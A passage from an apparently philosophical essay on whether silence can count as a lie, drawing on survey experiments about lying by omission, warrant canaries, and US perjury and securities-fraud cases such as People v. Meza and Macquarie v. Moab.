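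A sender who discloses something can still mislead people by choosing what to show. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which senders picked verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and found that this selection often distorted communication more than concealment did. Fallis warns that half-truths can be as misleading and as dangerous as outright lies. But some senders in the experiment, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", disclosed more than the theory predicted, even though no rule required them to.

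## Do ordinary speakers and courts count such silence as a lie?

Philosophers disagree about whether Anne lies, but we can also look at how other people use the word. Chernak and colleagues ran five experiments on lying by omission with U.S. adults recruited online. American courts have faced a similar question when prosecutors or investors accused someone of making a false or misleading statement by keeping quiet.

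### Bob and the lime-green paint

In the first experiment, participants read about Bob and Mary, who own a painting supplies shop. Mary asks Bob to tell her when lime-green paint is running low so that they can buy more, but Bob doesn't want to. When he sees that the paint is running low, he either says nothing or tells her that they have plenty. Participants then answered "Did Bob lie to Mary?" When Bob made the false statement, 92% said yes. When he kept quiet, 58% said yes, which is too close to an even split to show which way people lean.

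Readers may have disagreed because they imagined different arrangements between the two owners. If Bob had agreed to report on the paint, Mary could infer from his silence that they had enough, and some readers might have counted that silence as a false message. The second experiment therefore used two versions of the story, one in which Bob explicitly agreed to be responsible for giving Mary this information and one in which he explicitly refused. In both, he later saw that the paint was running low and kept quiet. Of those who read that he had agreed, 85% said he lied, compared with 41% of those who read that he had refused.

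This experiment comes closest to the puzzle. Bob behaves the same way in both versions when the paint runs low. The versions differ in whether he and Mary both expect him to speak up, and so in whether she can learn anything from his silence. Mary can still infer less from silence than the muddy children can, because Bob has no fixed time to report. If she hears nothing on Tuesday, he may not have looked at the shelves.

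But the result has another explanation, which Chernak and colleagues raise. Bob may have agreed in bad faith, already intending not to report. He would then have lied aloud before he kept quiet. The story makes this easy to believe, because right after his promise it mentions that he is reluctant to buy more paint. Anne made no promise, so if readers were condemning Bob's promise, their verdict doesn't apply to her. Chernak and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive and no longer endorse its design. A better test might have Bob agree sincerely and change his mind later, or have a manager impose the rule without asking him.

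It is also surprising that 41% accused Bob of lying after he had refused. He had told Mary not to rely on him, so his silence gave her no reason to believe anything about the paint. Some readers may have said yes because they disapproved of Bob and had no other way to say so.

In their third experiment, Chernak and colleagues reused the first story but asked participants to tick every description that applied to Bob. The options were that he withheld information about whether they had enough paint, told Mary they had enough, lied to her about it, or misled her about it. When Bob kept quiet, 96% ticked "withheld", 25% ticked "misled" and 6% ticked "lied". When he made the false statement, 83% ticked "lied".

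Some of the drop from 58% to 6% may come from the wording. The first question didn't specify what the lie would be about, whereas the new option mentioned the amount of paint. Someone who thought Bob had deceived Mary about his willingness to help could say yes to the first and leave the second blank. Leaving an option blank is also weaker evidence than answering no. Even when the story stated that Bob told Mary they had plenty, 19% of readers didn't tick the option saying he told her they had enough. But if people miss boxes at about this rate, missed boxes can't explain why 94% left "lied" blank when he kept quiet.

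The fourth experiment tested whether people would call silence a lie when more was at stake. Bob and Mary own a hardware shop. In one version, Mary wants to know when paint is running low, and in the other, whether it has tested positive for toxins. Bob can't be bothered and keeps quiet. More people called this a lie when the paint was toxic, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The fifth experiment used six stories with different settings and topics, and the pattern was the same in all of them.

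| Experiment | Participants | How they answered | Called the silence a lie | Called the false statement a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lime-green paint | 105 | yes or no | 58% | 92% |
| 2. Bob had agreed to report | 54 | yes or no | 85% | not tested |
| 2. Bob had refused to report | 51 | yes or no | 41% | not tested |
| 3. Lime-green paint | 105 | ticked all that applied | 6% | 83% |
| 4. Paint running low | 105 | ticked all that applied | 14% | 91% |
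| 4. Toxic paint | 105 | ticked all that applied | 25% | 96% |
| 5. Six stories | 616 | ticked all that applied | 15% | 87% |

Chernak and colleagues conclude that lying in the ordinary sense probably requires an assertion, and that people who call an omission a lie do so "for lack of a better word". But they count any use of an established signal as an assertion, including an agreed silence. The experiments therefore suggest that most people wouldn't call Anne a liar if she merely withheld what she knew, but they don't show whether people would take her staying put as a signal. To find out, the researchers could have combined the agreement from the second experiment with the list of options from the third, and let readers say whether Bob lied *about the paint* rather than about his intentions.

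The figure of 25% for "misled" also needs care, because it doesn't necessarily show that only a minority would accuse Anne of deceiving Bill, let alone of lying to him. The first story doesn't mention what Mary came to believe. She may not have thought about the paint at all, and Bob may only have wanted to avoid buying more. Anne's silence, however, gives Bill a definite false belief, and in the most important case she intends it to.

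### Warrant canaries

Silence has no agreed meaning in Bob and Mary's shop. Some internet companies have deliberately given it one with the warrant canary, a regular statement that the company has received no secret order for its users' data. In the United States, such an order may be a "national security letter", which the FBI can issue without a judge's prior approval, often with a gag order attached. *What is a warrant canary?*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives the example of an internet provider that reports every six months that it has received no such letters. One company put up a notice saying that the FBI had not been there and told readers to watch closely for its removal.

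The legal argument for warrant canaries depends on the difference between omission and commission. A gag order may be able to silence a company, but EFF argues that the government should not be able to make it publish a falsehood. Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, uses the term "zombie" canary for a statement that a company must keep publishing after it has become false. She argues that courts should apply their strictest free-speech test to any order requiring one. She also suggests that judges may be more reluctant to compel an act than to forbid one, even for the same purpose.

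When EFF published its guide in 2014, no court had yet upheld the use of warrant canaries. Twitter sued that year for the right to publish one. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit upheld the government's refusal to let the company publish how many national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013 (*Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland, et al*). The Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* warns that in Australia, a company can't lawfully take down a canary in response to several types of warrant, so for those warrants the law in effect treats an informative silence as a disclosure.

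In practice, canaries have been hard to interpret. Apple dropped its canary in September 2014, and observers speculated that it had received a secret order. Wexler thinks this was probably a false alarm caused by a change in the format of Apple's reports. EFF and several partners monitored canaries for a year and closed the project in 2016, when their list had grown from eleven canaries to almost seventy. They saw numerous false alarms because some companies updated their canaries days or weeks late, moved them to another address or changed the wording slightly, and some canaries vanished and later came back unchanged.

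A late canary creates the same problem as Henrietta II's letters, because readers can't tell whether the statement is gone or only delayed. The company can't easily correct readers who misread it, either. In 2018, the storage company SpiderOak replaced its canary and then explained that the old one hadn't died. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, pointed out that a company with a secret order might have to give the same explanation, so nobody could tell whether to believe it.

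A company that kept publishing the canary after an order arrived would be deceiving its users with an ordinary written lie. Dropping it just to alarm them would be much closer to Anne's trick. If Apple only changed the format of its report, its silence was more like that of the child with the stuck boot, because readers drew a false conclusion from it but Apple hadn't used the signal to tell them anything.

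### The juror who did not raise his hand

In October 1984, a court in Monterey County, California, was choosing a jury to try Arthur Ramirez for burglary. Ramirez was married to the sister of Eric Meza, one of the prospective jurors. They had all sworn to answer questions about their qualifications "well and truly". The judge introduced Ramirez and his lawyer and asked whether anybody knew them. One juror spoke up and another raised a hand. "Anybody else? I see no hands," the judge said, and moved on. Meza had neither spoken nor raised his hand, and he was seated on the jury.

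The next morning, the judge learned of the relationship and questioned Meza, who said he had wanted Ramirez to go back to prison because of what Ramirez had done to Meza's sister. The judge told Meza he had lied under oath. Prosecutors later charged him with perjury. Under Californian law, a person commits perjury if, under oath, he wilfully "states as true any material matter which he knows to be false". A trial court set the charge aside, ruling that a failure to answer can't be perjury.

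In *People v. Meza*, Brauer (1987) wrote the appeal court's opinion reversing that order. The argument starts from California's Evidence Code, which defines conduct to include passive and nonverbal behaviour and counts nonverbal conduct as a statement if the person intends it as a substitute for words. Silence intended that way can therefore be a statement.

Brauer then explains why jurors could use silence this way. When a judge tells jurors to raise their hands if their answer is yes, the judge in effect tells those whose answer is no to keep their hands down. Courts had long questioned jurors in groups, which would hardly be efficient if every juror had to say "no" to every question. In Meza's case, there was evidence that the judge and the other jurors understood silence to mean no.

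The court ruled that there was enough evidence for the prosecution of Meza to go ahead, which required only a reasonable suspicion. It did not convict him or decide that he had lied. Whoever tried the case would have to decide whether he intended his silence to mean "No". Brauer also limited the decision to prospective jurors who have sworn to answer truthfully and whom the court questions as a group "where silence means 'No'".

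This reasoning supports the view that Anne lies, because the father's rule also tells the children who don't know to stay where they are. Like the philosophers' traditional definition, it distinguishes the trickster from a child who hasn't heard the question or can't move. Meza told the judge he only vaguely remembered the question about Ramirez. A juror who had been daydreaming would have kept his hand down too, but he wouldn't have meant it as an answer.

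A harder case is a juror who understood the question and hoped nobody would notice him. He wants the judge to keep believing he is a stranger to the defendant, but he may not think of himself as telling the judge so. The trickster in the puzzle can make the same defence, since she needs the others to believe she doesn't know, but doesn't need them to think she is communicating with them. Under Brauer's definition, the answer depends on whether the juror intended his silence to substitute for words, which the jury at a perjury trial has to infer from the circumstances.

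Ramirez was also in the courtroom. He had once fought with Meza and may have recognised him, but he didn't speak up when Meza joined the jury. The judge had put the question only to the jurors, so even if Ramirez knew who Meza was, his silence at that point wasn't an answer to any question.

### A true answer that leaves something out

In another Californian case, a judge asked prospective jurors a double question: "Anybody in your immediate family or yourself been arrested?" Angelo Cabe replied that one of his boys had been arrested. This was true, but Cabe had been arrested too. Prosecutors charged him with perjury and argued that by not mentioning his own arrest he had intentionally told the court that he had none.

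Boren (1998), in *Cabe v. Superior Court*, ordered the trial court to set the charge aside. The opinion follows a 1973 US Supreme Court decision about Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. When a lawyer asked Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he replied that the company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account for years. The Supreme Court acknowledged that his answer implied he had never had a personal one, but held that it was not perjury because it was literally true and the lawyer should have asked a further question.

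On the traditional definition of lying, Bronston's reply misleads without being a lie, like Mary's remark to her boyfriend about Valentino's illness. The same is true of Cabe's reply if he meant it to suggest that only his son had been arrested. But Boren points out that Cabe could also have been declining to answer the second half of the question. The judge should have asked him again.

Boren agrees with Brauer that silence can be perjury but finds that Cabe's case is different. According to Boren, the judge in Meza's case had told the jurors that not raising a hand would count as answering no. The judge was less explicit in the record Brauer quotes, where he asked whether anybody knew Ramirez, remarked that he saw no more hands, and did not specifically ask for raised hands until later questions. Brauer thinks it was enough that a reasonable person would have realised how the court would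 interpret silence.

This difference matters for the muddy children because their father tells those who know to step forward but never says he will treat the others as having answered "I don't know". Anne hasn't used a code for silence if such a code must be explicit, but she probably has if it is enough that everyone in her position would realise how the others will interpret her silence.

Cabe had also kept quiet when the judge asked whether the jurors knew of anything else that might bias them. The prosecution suggested that this silence could be perjury too. Boren rejected the suggestion because nobody could supply the judge's exact words and there was no evidence that the judge had told Cabe he had to respond. Boren readily accepted that jurors should volunteer anything that might make them seem biased, but this general duty was not enough to make Cabe's silence a false statement.

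### A company with a duty to disclose

The US Supreme Court directly considered whether a duty is enough in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored oil and other liquids, including a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would limit the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the heavy fuel oil had declined, and its share price fell by 41%.

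Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie for securities fraud. American companies must describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their income. Moab argued that Macquarie had misled investors by breaking this requirement. A lower court agreed that the breach alone could support the claim. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and sent the case back.

The fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), forbids false statements of material fact. It also forbids leaving out material facts needed to keep "the statements made" from being misleading. The Court held that this second part covers half-truths but not pure omissions, which it defined as saying nothing when the circumstances don't give the silence any particular meaning. If a child eats a whole cake, not telling his parents is a pure omission, and telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

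Moab, supported by the US government, argued that investors can draw conclusions from silence, as the muddy children do. Investors know that companies must report all known trends, so when a report doesn't mention a threat, they can infer that the company doesn't know of one. The Court rejected this argument because it would make the words "statements made" in the rule pointless. Another securities law expressly punishes companies for leaving required facts out of certain documents, and that provision would also be pointless if every such omission were already a misleading half-truth.

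These reasons support reading the rule narrowly, but they don't show that investors learn nothing from what a company leaves out, or that nobody could deceive investors this way. The Court also relied on dictionaries that define a statement as something written or spoken, whereas California's Evidence Code explicitly includes nonverbal conduct. So the Supreme Court's decision, though more recent and from a higher court, doesn't undermine Brauer's reasoning about jurors.

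Anne's staying put isn't a pure omission by the Court's definition, because the father's rule gives it a particular meaning. The same would be true of the silence of the child who ate the cake if his parents had asked whoever ate it to raise a hand. But neither silence would necessarily be a "statement made" under the securities rule. The Court expressly declined to decide what that phrase covers.

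Investors also have weaker grounds for their inference than the children do. The father's rule leaves no room for judgement, but a company has to judge whether a trend is likely to have a material effect. A missing warning may therefore mean only that its managers thought the effect would be small.

### Is a duty to speak enough?

A duty to speak can make silence informative, but on the traditional definition, silence is a lie only if it also stands for an answer. A duty to speak is neither necessary nor sufficient for silence to stand for an answer.

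| | Silence stands for an answer | Silence does not stand for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **There is a duty to speak** | A juror keeps his hand down to answer "no" | A company leaves out a trend it should report |
| **There is no duty to speak** | A company drops its warrant canary | A neighbour doesn't tell Bill that he is clean |

The warrant canary shows that silence can convey information even when nobody has a duty to speak. No law requires a company to announce that it has received no secret orders, and a company that has never published a canary communicates nothing by not having one. Dropping a canary has meaning because the company has established a practice of publishing it for its readers. A company that drops its canary to frighten them misuses that practice, even though it had no duty to publish.

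Macquarie, by contrast, was legally required to report known trends, but nobody had asked it about the sulphur rule and then treated its silence as a reply. If it knew of the threat and kept quiet, it broke the reporting requirement. Calling this a lie would also require showing that leaving the trend out amounted to stating that there was none.

Anne clearly has a duty to step forward, so she belongs in the top row. Her column depends on whether the children treat her staying put as an answer. Brauer's argument supports putting her in the left-hand column, because the father sorts the children into those who step forward and those who don't, just as the judge sorted the jurors by their hands. The father also repeats his request after a silent round, much as the judge moved on after seeing no more hands.

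But the judge asked because he wanted to know whether any of the jurors knew Ramirez. The father can already work out who knows what, and is giving the children an exercise. When they stay put, he repeats his request, whether they don't know or are disobeying him, so his moving on doesn't show that he has accepted their silence as an answer. If anyone accepts it as an answer, Bill and Cath do.
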